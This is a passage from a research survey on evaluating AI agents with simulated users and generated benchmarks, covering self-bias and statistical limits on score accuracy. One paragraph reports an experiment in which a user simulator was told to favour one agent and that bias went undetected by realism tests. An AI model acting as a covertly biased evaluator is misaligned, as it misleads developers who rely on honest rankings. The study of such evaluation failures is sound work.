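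The researchers also grouped tasks by difficulty and averaged the gap between simulated and human success rates across the groups. They measured difficulty using the combined results of all the simulators, which largely avoids the selection problem in *Lost in Simulation*. Separate groups of people differed from one another by 8.1 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet differed from people by the same amount, GPT-4o by 9.6 points and GPT-5.1 by 17.2. The best simulators therefore predicted the agent's success about as well as another group of people. But choosing the best of 31 simulators after seeing the results somewhat overstates its accuracy, and a developer without human data would not know which one to choose.

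Realistic behaviour is a poor guide to that choice. On an index from 0 to 100 that combines conversational style, outcomes and ratings of the agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 60.3. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored highest, at 76.0, but its gap in success rates was larger, at 11.9 points. (Human groups scored 92.7 when compared with one another.)

Attempts to make simulators behave more like people have sometimes made their results less accurate. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the average gap in success rates rose from 18 to 29 points.

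*CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) reports a similar result on a later version of τ-bench, using 483 conversations with people. Giving Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite a persona from the existing PPol method made its messages harder to tell from people's, but increased its error in predicting the overall success rate from 21 to 34 points. The paper's own method reduced the error to 12 points with this model, but in other cases it did not always improve on a simulator without a persona.

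### What counts as success

A simulator that reproduced the human success rate exactly would still predict only whether the agent passes the benchmark's automatic check. Zhou and colleagues asked participants whether the agent had completed their task. Participants said it had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those that passed.

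Both the automatic check and the customers can be wrong about whether the agent resolved a request. The check accepts only one final state of the database, although there may be other acceptable ways to resolve the request. Customers cannot see the database and may not notice that the agent changed the wrong item. A company that wants to know how many customers will leave satisfied needs to ask them, because the check does not measure satisfaction.

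The agent's measured success rate with human participants may also be too high. The researchers used GPT-5 to discard conversations in which participants had not followed their instructions well enough. This removed careless work, but it may also have removed some of the confused users an agent would meet in practice. If so, simulators overstate the agent's success by more than the published difference.

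### Can simulated users rank agents?

Neither human study on τ-bench tested whether simulators put agents in the right order, because people spoke to only one agent in each. The order could be wrong, because a simulator may help some agents more than others. An agent that copes well with vague requests gains little from a customer who explains everything at once, whereas one that needs complete information gains a lot. Suppose that with people the first succeeds 70% of the time and the second 62%. If the simulator adds 5 points to the first and 16 to the second, the worse agent will come out ahead, 78% to 75%. (These numbers are invented.)

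In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) compared agent rankings from real and simulated users, using real projects instead of role-play. They used 351 sessions in which people worked with agents on projects such as web apps and games. A judge model labelled each user reaction, for example as accepting the work or asking for a correction, and the researchers ranked the agents by these reactions. They then had six simulators repeat the sessions. The simulator that behaved most like the real users did not produce the ranking that agreed best with the real users' reactions.

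The same researchers also told a simulator to favour one agent by excusing its errors and giving it warmer feedback. This shifted the ranking, but none of four existing sets of tests for user simulators detected the bias. A simulator can therefore pass tests of realism and still rank agents unfairly. Because the researchers created the bias on purpose, the experiment does not show how often it occurs naturally.

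There is better evidence that simulated users can rank search engines. *SimEval-IR* (2026) ranked ten search systems using simulators that took account of each result's relevance. These rankings were similar to those from recorded relevance judgments, with a tau of at least 0.77 on every dataset, but the comparison did not involve live searchers. How well a simulator ranked the systems had almost no correlation (0.09) with whether a classifier could tell its search sessions from real ones, though it correlated moderately with some other measures of realism.

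For comparing systems, generated requests have been most reliable when tuning how many passages a retriever returns. They are less reliable for choosing between answering models and for assessing any feature whose value depends on how people word their requests, such as keyword search. A developer of customer-service agents can use a simulator to find weaknesses cheaply, but would need people to confirm which of two agents is better.

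The document studies don't support taking a score on generated questions at face value as a prediction of live performance. On τ-bench, the best simulators produced success rates close to those with people, but identifying those simulators required the human data. The people were mostly playing roles, so their results only approximate how an agent would perform with real customers seeking refunds.

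## Benchmarks used to score the model that wrote them

Developers often have the strongest available model write a benchmark, and people also want to know that model's score. Several research groups have measured self-bias, a model's advantage on questions it wrote, and investigated its causes.

### A formula for self-bias

It isn't enough to compare a model's score on its own questions with its score on human-written ones, because generated questions can be easier for every model, as some of the generated exam questions were. In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), who include several of BenchMaker's creators, therefore compare the model with a group of reference models. They define self-bias as

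*B* = *s*/*a* − *s*ₕ/*a*ₕ,

where *s* is the model's score on the benchmark it wrote and *a* is the reference models' average score there. On a human-written benchmark, the same two quantities are *s*ₕ and *a*ₕ. A positive *B* means that the model does better, relative to the others, on its own benchmark.

Suppose models A, B and C all serve as reference models. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Human-written benchmark | Benchmark written by A |
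|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 78% |
| Model B | 70% | 77% |
| Model C | 50% | 55% |
| Average | 60% | 70% |

Model A's self-bias is 78/70 − 60/60, or 0.11. B and C score a tenth higher on A's questions, so A would have scored 66% if the questions had merely been easier. It scored 78%, and the extra 12 points from answering its own questions move it from second place to first.

The formula understates this advantage because the average includes A's inflated score. With only B and C as reference models, the self-bias would be 78/66 − 60/60, or 0.18. Yuan and colleagues also included the generator among their reference models, but they used seven, so the effect was much smaller.

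An easier test leaves the ratios between models' scores unchanged only if it raises all scores in the same proportion. On a very easy test, every score approaches 100%, so every ratio approaches 1. A weak model that wrote such a test would appear to favour itself, and a strong one would appear to disadvantage itself.

Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each wrote questions using BenchMaker. Their average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics, measured against MATH, and 0.058 in language understanding, measured against MMLU-Pro. If the reference models averaged 60%, biases of this size would raise a model's score on its own benchmark by about 6 points in mathematics and 3.5 in language understanding.

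A few models did relatively badly on most of the generated benchmarks, including those that other models wrote. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to leakage, which would have raised these models' scores on the human-written questions. Their test for leakage supports this, but it measures much the same gap between human-written and generated benchmarks, so it is not independent evidence.

### Wrong labels, favourite topics and familiar wording

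Yuan and colleagues then tested three possible sources of self-bias separately. To test labels, they kept the human-written questions but replaced the human answers with the model's own. To test wording, they had the model rephrase the human-written questions and kept the human answers. To test topics, they had o3-mini, an OpenAI model standing in for human annotators, reword and answer the model's questions.

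| Source of the advantage | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own labels | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Its choice of topics | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Its wording | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Self-bias on its complete benchmark | 0.103 | 0.058 |

Labels matter most on both tasks. The three parts add up to more than the whole, so either they overlap or at least one is too high. The figure for labels may be too high because a model probably makes more mistakes on difficult human-written questions than on questions it chose to write.

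A model is more likely to match labels it wrote itself than labels written by a model that tends to answer differently. Suppose that model A answers a question with "3" in 80% of attempts and "4" in 20%, while model B does the reverse. Whichever answer is correct, A's answer on a new attempt matches the label with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68, if A wrote the label, and 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.32, if B wrote it.

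Yuan and colleagues prove a general version. Averaged over a group of models, the expected score with self-written labels is never lower than with labels from a randomly chosen member of the group. The difference is

(1/2*T*²) Σ (*p*ᵢ(*y*) − *p*ⱼ(*y*))²,

where *T* is the number of models, *p*ᵢ(*y*) is the probability that model *i* gives answer *y*, and the sum covers all pairs of models and all answers. If two models make the same mistakes equally often, the difference between them is zero. Having one of them label the questions for the other then removes none of the advantage.

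### How well the remedies work

Silencer, the paper's method, combines several generators. They share their lists of topics, reword one another's questions and receive one another's answers before choosing a label. The method then pools their questions, giving more weight to generators whose benchmarks agree with the pooled results. Yuan and colleagues also tested these steps on a third task, commonsense reasoning.

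| Average self-bias | Mathematics | Language understanding | Commonsense reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BenchMaker alone | 0.121 | 0.080 | 0.110 |
| With shared topics, rewording and label checks | 0.100 | 0.052 | 0.093 |
| With the questions also pooled | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.018 |
| With weighted pooling | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

The first row differs from the earlier averages because these experiments used many random selections from a larger set of 16 reference models.

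The label checks alone reduced self-bias only slightly, from 0.121 to 0.111 in mathematics, even though labels were its main source. The generator still made the final decision about each label, and the share of labels that o3-mini judged correct rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%.

Pooling questions from several generators reduced self-bias far more, mostly through dilution. If seven generators each write a seventh of the questions, each has an advantage on only a seventh of the test. Dilution alone would reduce a self-bias of 0.100 to about 0.033 with three generators and 0.014 with seven. With equal weights, the researchers measured 0.031 and 0.008. The further reduction probably occurs because the other generators have the same kind of advantage on their own questions. A model that wrote none of the questions has no such advantage, so a pooled benchmark may still slightly favour its generators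 over other models.

The full method also raised the correlation with scores on the human-written benchmark from 0.79 to 0.94 in mathematics and from 0.65 to 0.81 in commonsense reasoning, while using about 30% more computation. But if the generated questions were easier for all models, either measure would hardly change, so the absolute scores could still be too high.

### Writing the texts, scoring the translations, or both

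The tests in *SILENCER* have one recorded answer per question. A text can have many good translations, so translation tests need a judge, and developers may use the model that wrote the test. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of using a model as test writer and as judge, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. The main experiments tested translation into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo, which have little test material, using 200 texts for each language.

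In one condition, a model wrote the texts, and MetricX-QE, a scoring program unrelated to the three models, judged the translations. In another, the model judged translations of human-written texts from the FLORES-200 collection. In the last, the model both wrote the texts and judged the translations.

Xu and colleagues converted the scores into ranks from 1 to 3 for each text. They compared the average rank a model received on its own benchmark with the average it received on the other two models' benchmarks. The table shows how many places higher each model came on its own. (The paper reports these numbers with a minus sign.)

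| The model's role | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Scores the translations | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Does both | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

On average, models gained 0.15 places when they only wrote the texts, 0.35 when they only did the scoring, and 0.37 when they did both. All three models had significantly more self-bias when they did both than when they only wrote the texts, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound. But Gemini and GPT-4.1 had more self-bias when they only did the scoring than when they did both. This comparison is rough because the texts were different, but the results don't establish that doing both is worse than scoring alone.

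### Three benchmarks with three winners

These are the average ranks when each model did both jobs. Lower is better, and the averages are below 2 because models often tied.

| Model ranked | Gemini's benchmark | GPT-4.1's benchmark | Claude's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Every model came first on its own benchmark, including Claude, which came last on the other two. Claude's self-bias is 0.55, which is the average of 1.56 and 1.78, minus 1.12.

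Some of that 0.55 may come from the other models' benchmarks. Those written by Gemini and GPT-4.1 favoured the models that wrote them, which lowered Claude's relative standing, so even a fair benchmark by Claude would have appeared biased in its favour. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they measure self-preference relative to other models, and that human rankings would be a better standard.

### Why uniform source texts matter

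A model can gain an advantage by writing texts that it can translate easily. When Xu and colleagues asked models for a text together with its translation, the translations were better than when they asked for the text alone. For Gemini's Bemba texts, the error score fell from 8.5 to 2.7. The researchers infer that models avoid material they cannot translate well. This does not fully explain self-bias, which remained when the researchers asked for the text alone.

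Each model's texts were also unusually alike. Although the prompt specified a topic, style and length to ensure variety, a model's texts shared more short sequences of letters with each other than with the other two models' texts. If a model keeps reusing phrases that it translates well, its score will benefit each time. When it acts as a judge, it may also give higher scores to translations in a familiar style.

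The most uniform texts were faulty, repeating the same words over and over. This happened in about 22% of Gemini's Bemba and Aymara texts, 6% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's. In one Aymara text about mobile phones, Gemini wrote the word *lurawinak* dozens of times, then translated the passage as a normal sentence.

Xu and colleagues suggest that such repairs contribute to self-bias. According to their percentages, Gemini removed the repetition from 12 of the 89 faulty texts it had written, while GPT-4.1 did so for 8 of them and Claude for 5. But an advantage on four to seven texts out of 400 can explain little of Gemini's self-bias, and Claude had the largest overall self-bias without writing any such texts.

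The direct test of variety was more informative. The researchers selected the 50 texts most similar to the model's other texts, and the 50 least similar, from each set of 200 in Bemba and Aymara.

| Self-bias, in places | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes only, most similar texts | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Writes only, most varied texts | 0.17 | 0.20 | −0.05 |
| Does both, most similar texts | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
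| Does both, most varied texts | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.60 |

Using more varied texts removed about a third of the advantage Gemini and GPT-4.1 gained from writing the texts, and all of Claude's. The paper describes Claude's improvement as the most modest, but its figures show the largest change for Claude. When the models also scored the translations, most of the bias remained, and GPT-4.1's hardly changed. Choosing varied texts therefore does not make it safe for a model to score its own translations.

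Self-bias was much smaller when the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara, at no more than 0.15 places. Xu and colleagues attribute this to models writing more varied text in languages they know well. They report a similar pattern on general chatbot questions, describing self-bias as near zero in English and Korean. That is true of Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1 favoured itself by about 0.2 places in both languages, as much as in Bemba.

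### Does self-bias disappear in larger models?

*Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark* (Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad, 2024), an earlier study, suggested that self-bias was mainly a problem with small models. It compared a larger and a smaller model from each of the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mixtral families. Each model wrote test data for six datasets, covering tasks such as recognising what a customer wants and finding names in a text.

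A model's bias factor is its lead over the average model on data it generated, minus its average lead on data from the other generators. A model that beats the average by eight percentage points on its own data and by three on the other generators' data has a bias factor of 0.05. Calculating the bias factor doesn't require a human-written benchmark.

| Family | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
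| GPT-4o | +0.033 | +0.019 |
| Llama 3 | −0.016 | −0.035 |
| Mixtral | +0.016 | +0.061 |

The Llama figures are recalculated from the six dataset results. The paper lists −0.095 for the larger Llama model, which is the sum of its six results, not their average.

Maheshwari and colleagues concluded that smaller models, but not larger ones, favour their own data. Only the Mixtral pair fits that conclusion, and the smaller Mixtral model's average depends heavily on one result of 0.223. Without that result, its average would be 0.030, close to the larger model's 0.022 on the same five datasets.

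Later work doesn't support the conclusion either. Xu and colleagues found self-bias in three of the leading models of 2025, and *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found it in the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Developers therefore can't assume that a more capable model will write a benchmark that doesn't favor it.

### Evaluating a model other than the generator

The usual precaution is to leave the generator out of the evaluation. *RankJudge*, a benchmark that measures how well models judge conversations, tests this precaution directly. The generator writes two conversations about the same document and puts a flaw into one. The evaluated model must identify the worse conversation, the turn that contains the flaw and the type of flaw.

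When GPT-5.5 wrote the benchmark's conversations, it ranked second of 21 models and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked eleventh. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them, it rose to third and GPT-5.5 fell to seventh. The other 19 models kept almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.98, and the only two large moves were by the models that wrote the conversations. The exact ranks are uncertain because the second set contained only 107 usable pairs of conversations.

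The three benchmarks in Xu and colleagues' study also agreed when the models that generated them were not among those being ranked. All three ranked Gemma 3 first, Mistral Large second and Qwen3 third for translation from Bemba. These open models differed clearly in quality, which made them easier to rank.

Excluding the model that wrote a benchmark may not prevent inflated scores if the evaluated model comes from the same developer. Gheyi and colleagues, for example, used one OpenAI model to generate C snippets and mainly tested another on them, although Google's Gemini had almost the same accuracy on a sample. Evidence from other benchmarks suggests that models from the generator's developer usually gain little, with some large exceptions.

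Zheng and colleagues compared eight families of models on computer science questions written by language models. GPT models scored 2.6 points higher on their own family's questions than on other families' questions, while Claude scored 9.1 points lower and Qwen 3.1 points lower. But the evaluated models as a group also scored lower on the questions written by Claude and Qwen. After a rough adjustment for difficulty, Claude scored about six points lower on its own family's questions and Qwen about one point higher.

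In *DevBench*, Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues (2026) had models from three developers write 1,800 code-completion tasks, then ran tests on the code nine newer models produced. After adjusting for factors such as programming language and length, they found no significant advantage for models from the same family as the task's generator. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) reports a similar result for four families, none of which came first on its own benchmark.

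A model's score can be badly inflated on tasks written by its own model family, even when the average gain across models is near zero. In *DynamicMCPBench*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on tasks that require software tools. On average, models scored only 0.5 points higher on tasks written by their own family, but GLM-5.1 completed 71.9% of its family's tasks and 46.4% of the rest. GPT-5.4-mini had a similar gap of 28 points.

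Kamiński and colleagues then recalculated each model's score without the tasks written by models in its own family. GLM-5.1 fell from 50.3% to 46.4% and from second place to third, but the overall ranking hardly changed. Excluding these tasks is a good remedy for any benchmark with several generators, as long as its creators record which model wrote each task. Each model is then scored on a slightly different set of tasks, so the generators' tasks should be similar in difficulty.

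Models from different developers can also be related through their training data. *Preference Leakage* (2025) describes experiments in which language models judged the answers of other models that had been trained on generated text. The judges' bias toward the trained model averaged 23.6% when the judge itself had written the training text, 8.9% when a model from the same series had, and 2.8% when the writer was from the same family but a different series. These figures concern scoring rather than question-writing, but they show that a model can acquire a generator's tendencies by training on its output, even if the two models have different developers.

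Kumarappan and colleagues acknowledge that using several generators cannot remove the effects of training data that most code models share. Similarities in models' style pose a comparable problem. In Parikh's study, models from many developers favoured the same one-word answers, so a supposedly unrelated model may share some of the generator's preferences and mistakes. If all the models had the same advantage, all their scores would be too high, and comparing scores across generators would not reveal it.

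### What a reference tool removes

An independent reference tool can check answers instead of the generator. This removes biased scoring and, if the tool checks the right thing, the wrong labels that the generator and related models would repeat. In *SILENCER*'s experiments, only the effects of topics and wording would remain. If those effects are additive, self-bias would fall from 0.103 to about 0.045 in mathematics and from 0.058 to about 0.014 in language understanding.

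The translation experiments used MetricX-QE, which isn't strictly a reference tool because it estimates quality, but is independent of the three models that wrote the texts. Scoring the translations with it removed about half of Gemini's self-bias, a fifth of GPT-4.1's and more than four fifths of Claude's. The rest of the bias came from the texts themselves, which no scoring method can change.

A fixed answer key doesn't always protect as well as an independent tool. In *RankJudge*, the instructions to the generator determine the correct answers, so no model scores the results. GPT-5.5 still did much better at judging conversations it had written, possibly because it relied on the same understanding of flaws such as "evasion" or "disorganized" when writing and when judging.

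Automatic scoring can even reward a model for working in the same way as the generator. In *DynamicMCPBench*, a model first completes each task while the software records how the tools respond. Evaluated models then receive responses from this recording instead of from the tools themselves. A reasonable request gets an error if it has no close match in the recording. A model that approaches tasks as the generator did is less likely to get these errors.

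Developers can reduce the advantage from favourable inputs by restricting what the generator can write. For *SOMA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about human movement in first-person video, Gemini 2.5 Flash filled in fixed templates, and rules derived the right and wrong answers from human annotations. The researchers also removed questions that Gemini and at least one of three other models could answer without the video. This filter makes it harder for Gemini to succeed by guessing, but it may also disadvantage all four models relative to models that weren't used for filtering.

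## How much error a reference tool, a catalogue and a small real sample can rule out

Removing self-bias does not show how closely a model's score on a generated benchmark matches its performance on real cases. Developers usually offer one of three safeguards as evidence that the two are close: an independent reference tool, a catalogue of real errors, or a small sample of real cases. We can use simple algebra to calculate the most error that each can rule out.

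### Errors from labels and errors from instances

Let *M* be a model's measured accuracy on a generated benchmark and *R* its accuracy on real cases. Let *G* be the accuracy it would have on the generated instances if every recorded answer were correct. Then

*M* − *R* = (*M* − *G*) + (*G* − *R*).

*M* − *G* is the label part of the error, because *M* and *G* use the same instances and differ only in the recorded answers. *G* − *R* is the instance part, because *G* and *R* both use correct answers and differ only in the instances.

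The error in measured accuracy from wrong labels cannot exceed the share of labels that are wrong, because correcting a label can change the model's mark only on that instance. If 3% of the labels are wrong, correcting them all moves the accuracy up or down by at most three percentage points.

Using TypeChef's verdicts as labels would have mislabelled 2,027 of the 5,000 C snippets, or 40.5%, and lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy by 37.9 points. The drop is slightly below the 40.5-point limit because the model would have lost credit for 1,962 of the mislabelled snippets and gained it for the other 65. The limit applies to accuracy but not to precision, which would have dropped by about 70 points.

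Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, studied language models that judge other models' answers. They prove that if the judge marks a given share of answers wrongly, the score can be too high or too low by that full share. The order of two models is therefore certain only if their true scores differ by more than twice that share. Leading models often differ by only a few points, so the judge would have to be right more than 99% of the time.

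They also prove that labels from a weak model can completely reverse a ranking. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and every evaluated model correctly answers all the questions that the labelling model does. An evaluated model can then improve only by correcting more of the labelling model's mistakes, and it loses a mark for each correction.

Developers rarely know the share of wrong labels and have to estimate it by checking a sample. If 100 randomly chosen labels all prove correct, the true share of wrong ones could still be as high as about 3% (the upper 95% limit). If 300 all prove correct, that limit falls to 1%. Yuan and colleagues' hand check could not rule out a defect rate of up to 16%, so faulty questions could move a BenchMaker score by as much as 16 points.

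Running Clang on every configuration of the C snippets eliminates the label part of the error, at least if Clang's verdict is what the benchmark is supposed to measure, but it does not reduce the instance part. GPT-OSS-20B's 94.1% is an accurate score on those 5,000 snippets, but taken alone it is compatible with any score on real code. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) makes the general point that generated data cannot support a conclusion about the real world without some assumption about how they relate to real data.

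If generated instances are biased, adding more of them makes a confidence interval less likely to contain the true value. Hou and Wang (2026), in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, consider a survey question to which 45% of people would answer yes, while a language model playing the respondents answers yes 50% of the time. A 95% confidence interval contains the true 45% in 81.4% of repetitions with 100 generated answers, but in only 10.9% with 1,000, because the interval narrows around the model's 50%.

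### The coverage interval

A catalogue of real errors can limit the instance part, if it shows what share of real cases the benchmark represents. Call that share *c*. Suppose the model's accuracy on the types in the benchmark is *a*, with the types weighted as they occur in reality, and that it would be equally accurate on real cases of those types. Its accuracy on all other real cases is unknown. It might get every one of them wrong or every one right, so

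*ca* ≤ *R* ≤ *ca* + (1 − *c*).

If a benchmark covers 80% of real cases and a model is 95% accurate on those, its accuracy on all real cases is between 76% (0.8 × 95%), if it gets every uncovered case wrong, and 96% (76% + 20%), if it gets them all right. The width of the interval is always 1 − *c*, the share of real cases the benchmark doesn't cover.

| Coverage | Real accuracy, if the model scores 95% on covered types |
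|---|---|
| 95% | 90.3% to 95.3% |
| 90% | 85.5% to 95.5% |
| 80% | 76.0% to 96.0% |
| 50% | 47.5% to 97.5% |

The intervals are lopsided because a model that scores 95% on the benchmark can do at most 5 points better on the missing types but up to 95 points worse. At 80% coverage, the benchmark could therefore understate the model's overall accuracy by one point or overstate it by 19.

Statisticians developed this reasoning for surveys in which some people do not answer. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) derives the same result for missing data: the interval is as wide as the share of outcomes that are missing. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), William Cochran used such worst-case limits for surveys in 1953 but gave them up because they were often very wide. The economist Charles Manski revived them decades later. *Microeconometrics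 with Partial Identification* (2020) distinguishes this uncertainty from sampling error. Testing the model on ten times as many generated instances would not narrow the interval.

Further assumptions can narrow the range. If a developer has good reason to think the model gets at least half of the missing types right, the lower limit in the 80% example rises from 76% to 86%. But the developer then has to defend that assumption, which the benchmark cannot test.

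### When performance does not carry over

The coverage interval depends on the strong assumption that a model does equally well on generated and real cases of the same type. In Mahmud's comparison, models missed about three times as many natural bugs as injected ones in the same circuits. GPT-5.4 also did far worse on real newspaper errors than on those Iwamoto and colleagues inserted.

A developer who doubts the assumption can allow for accuracy on the covered types to be up to *d* higher or lower on real cases. The lower limit then becomes *c*(*a* − *d*) and the upper limit *c*(*a* + *d*) + (1 − *c*), with *a* − *d* and *a* + *d* kept between 0 and 100%. A difference of ten points widens the interval from 76%–96% to 68%–100%. For surveys, Hou and Wang recommend a similar calculation, which takes the largest plausible error for each group of respondents and averages these limits to get a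 limit on the total error. The result is only as good as the stated limits, which have to come from comparisons with real cases.

Coverage is also easy to miscalculate. Seven of the 15 error labels in the C seeds have a plausible counterpart in the generated snippets, but *c* is not 7/15, because it measures the share of cases rather than the share of error types. The catalogue concerns faulty code, so the relevant score is GPT-OSS-20B's recall of 97.4%. If those seven labels accounted for 90% of the compilation errors in real projects, the model's recall there would be between 87.7% and 97.7%, assuming the 97.4% held for those errors. If they accounted for 10%, it would be between 9.7% and 99.7%. Nobody has counted how often the 15 kinds occur, so the catalogue doesn't support either interval.

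Iwamoto and colleagues had counts of newspaper errors, which gave a coverage of 74%. Even if performance had carried over perfectly, the missing error types would have left a detector's recall uncertain by 26 points.

### Reweighting the benchmark

If developers know how common each type is among real cases, they can correct the benchmark's proportions without writing new instances. They calculate a score for each type, multiply it by the type's share of real cases, and add up the results.

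The C results show how much this can matter. The snippets that compile with only a warning about a redefined macro make up 6.2% of the benchmark, and GPT-OSS-20B is right about 29.8% of them. It is right about 98.4% of all the others. If such snippets made up 30% of the cases, its accuracy would be

0.30 × 29.8% + 0.70 × 98.4% = 77.8%,

compared with 94.1% on the benchmark as generated. If there were none, it would be 98.4%. The model's answers are the same in all three calculations. Each extra percentage point of these snippets lowers its accuracy by about 0.7 points, so nobody can say what the model would score on real code without knowing how often real programmers redefine macros.

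Reweighting also makes the score less precise, because a few instances count for more. In the 30% example, 309 snippets carry nearly a third of the weight. If all the snippets were independent, the 95% confidence interval would widen from about 0.7 points either way to about 1.6.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends weighting each subject in a benchmark by how often users encounter it, which it calls "exposure reweighting" and survey statisticians call post-stratification. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) weighted prompts by difficulty instead. A model had rewritten benchmark prompts in the styles of different people, but some rewrites failed, which could have left the new set too easy or too hard. The researchers therefore sorted the original prompts into ten groups by how well models did on them, then weighted the groups by their original sizes. This restored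 the original benchmark's mix of difficulty, though that mix may differ from that of real prompts.

A developer can reweight a benchmark without defining types. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) describes a way to predict a model's score on a new set of programming tasks from its results on an old one. The method weights each old task by its estimated probability in the new set divided by its estimated probability in the old set. The new tasks do not need answers, so a developer could in principle use a few thousand real prompts to reweight a generated benchmark.

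Reweighting cannot correct for a type that is absent, because there is no score to multiply. It also leaves any difference in difficulty within a type, and it can even increase the total error. Hou and Wang give an example with two groups of equal size, in which 30% and 70% of people would answer yes, or 50% overall. The generated sample has 70% of its respondents in the first group and 30% in the second, and 40% and 80% of them answer yes. That gives 52% overall, two points too high. Correcting the group sizes raises the figure to 60%, 10 points too high, because the wrong proportions had offset most of the error in the answers.

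The effect on rankings may be small. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) reweighted the results of 15 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU in three ways: equally by subject, by number of questions, and with double weight for 23 scientific and quantitative subjects. This changed the models' scores but not their order. A ranking will change only if the models have different strengths and the new weights favour one model's strengths, for example if one model handles redefined macros well and another does not.

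### Estimating how many cases a catalogue misses

Suppose a developer collects 50 real bugs and sorts them by type. (The numbers are invented.)

| Type of error | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Undeclared variable | 18 |
| Missing type definition | 12 |
| Wrong number of arguments | 8 |
| Missing bracket | 5 |
| Variable defined twice | 3 |
| Four other types | 1 each |

If a generator then writes instances of all nine types, the benchmark covers all 50 bugs. It probably misses other types of real bug, because the developer chose the nine types from these same 50.

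The Good–Turing method estimates how common those unseen types are. If *n*₁ types appear exactly once in a random sample of *N* cases, then unseen types make up about *n*₁/*N* of all cases. Here that is 4/50, or 8%, so the benchmark's coverage is about 92%. By the coverage interval, a model that scores 95% on the nine types would have a real accuracy between 87.4% and 95.4%.

If we set aside one of the 50 bugs at random, its type will be missing from the other 49 only if it was the sole example of that type. The chance of that is 4 in 50, and the next real bug should be about equally likely to be of a new type. The estimate is rough because it rests on only four bugs, and the true share could easily be half or twice as large.

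Good (1953), in *The population frequencies of species*, published the method and credited much of it to Alan Turing, who had suggested the formula to him some years earlier. The method estimates the share of cases that belong to unseen types, but gives much less information about how many such types there are. Efron and Thisted (1976) studied the vocabulary of Shakespeare, who used 31,534 different words, 14,376 of them only once. They calculated that he knew at least about 35,000 more, and noted that no upper limit is possible. Similarly, we can never prove that a catalogue lists every type of error, but we may be able to show that the missing types are rare.

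The estimate is valid only if the cases are a random sample, which Abal and colleagues' Linux bugs were not. Selecting for variety keeps rare types and skips repeats of common ones, such as undeclared variables, which makes *n*₁/*N* too large. Searching by keyword keeps finding the types that match the keywords, which makes it too small. To estimate a benchmark's coverage, a developer would do better to sort 50 randomly chosen bugs by type than to use a larger catalogue of selected ones.

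The sample must also come from real cases. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) applies Good–Turing to programs that generate test inputs, to estimate the chance that the next input will reveal something new. Applied to the C snippets, the method would imply that the generator had run out of new structures, because none of the 45 templates appears only once and the rarest appears 46 times. Yet real project files contain nested conditions, and none of the templates does. The calculation estimates what ChatGPT-5.2 would write next from the same prompt, which may have little to do with what programmers write.

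### What a few real cases can establish

Testing a model on real cases measures *R* directly, so it needs no assumption about coverage or about performance carrying over. But a small sample gives a very imprecise estimate.

Codex-GPT5.5 found four of the five natural faults that Gheyi and colleagues gave it. The usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of 45% to 115% for its detection rate, but a rate can't exceed 100%. The exact method in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits* (Clopper and Pearson, 1934) avoids this by calculating the limits directly from the probabilities of each result. It gives an interval from 28% to just over 99%. At the lower limit, a model would find four or more of five faults only 2.5% of the time, and at the upper limit it would find four or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

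Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several kinds of interval on simulated benchmarks. With 100 questions, the usual approximation contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time instead of 95%. It fails completely when a model gets every question right, because the interval then has no width, even with only three questions. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, and regard exact intervals as wider than necessary. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) describes the choice as a trade-off, because exact intervals never fall below their stated reliability, which is why some regulators require them. For four detections out of five, the Wilson interval is 38% to 96% and the Bayesian one, which starts by treating all detection rates as equally likely, is 36% to 96%, so five cases are not very informative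 with any of these methods.

| Faults found | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 28% to 99% |
| 16 of 20 | 56% to 94% |
| 40 of 50 | 66% to 90% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |
| 308 of 385 | 76% to 84% |

Even so, 100 real cases are enough to reveal a serious overstatement. If a model scores 95% on a large generated benchmark and finds 80 of 100 real faults, the benchmark overstates its performance by 8 to 24 percentage points.

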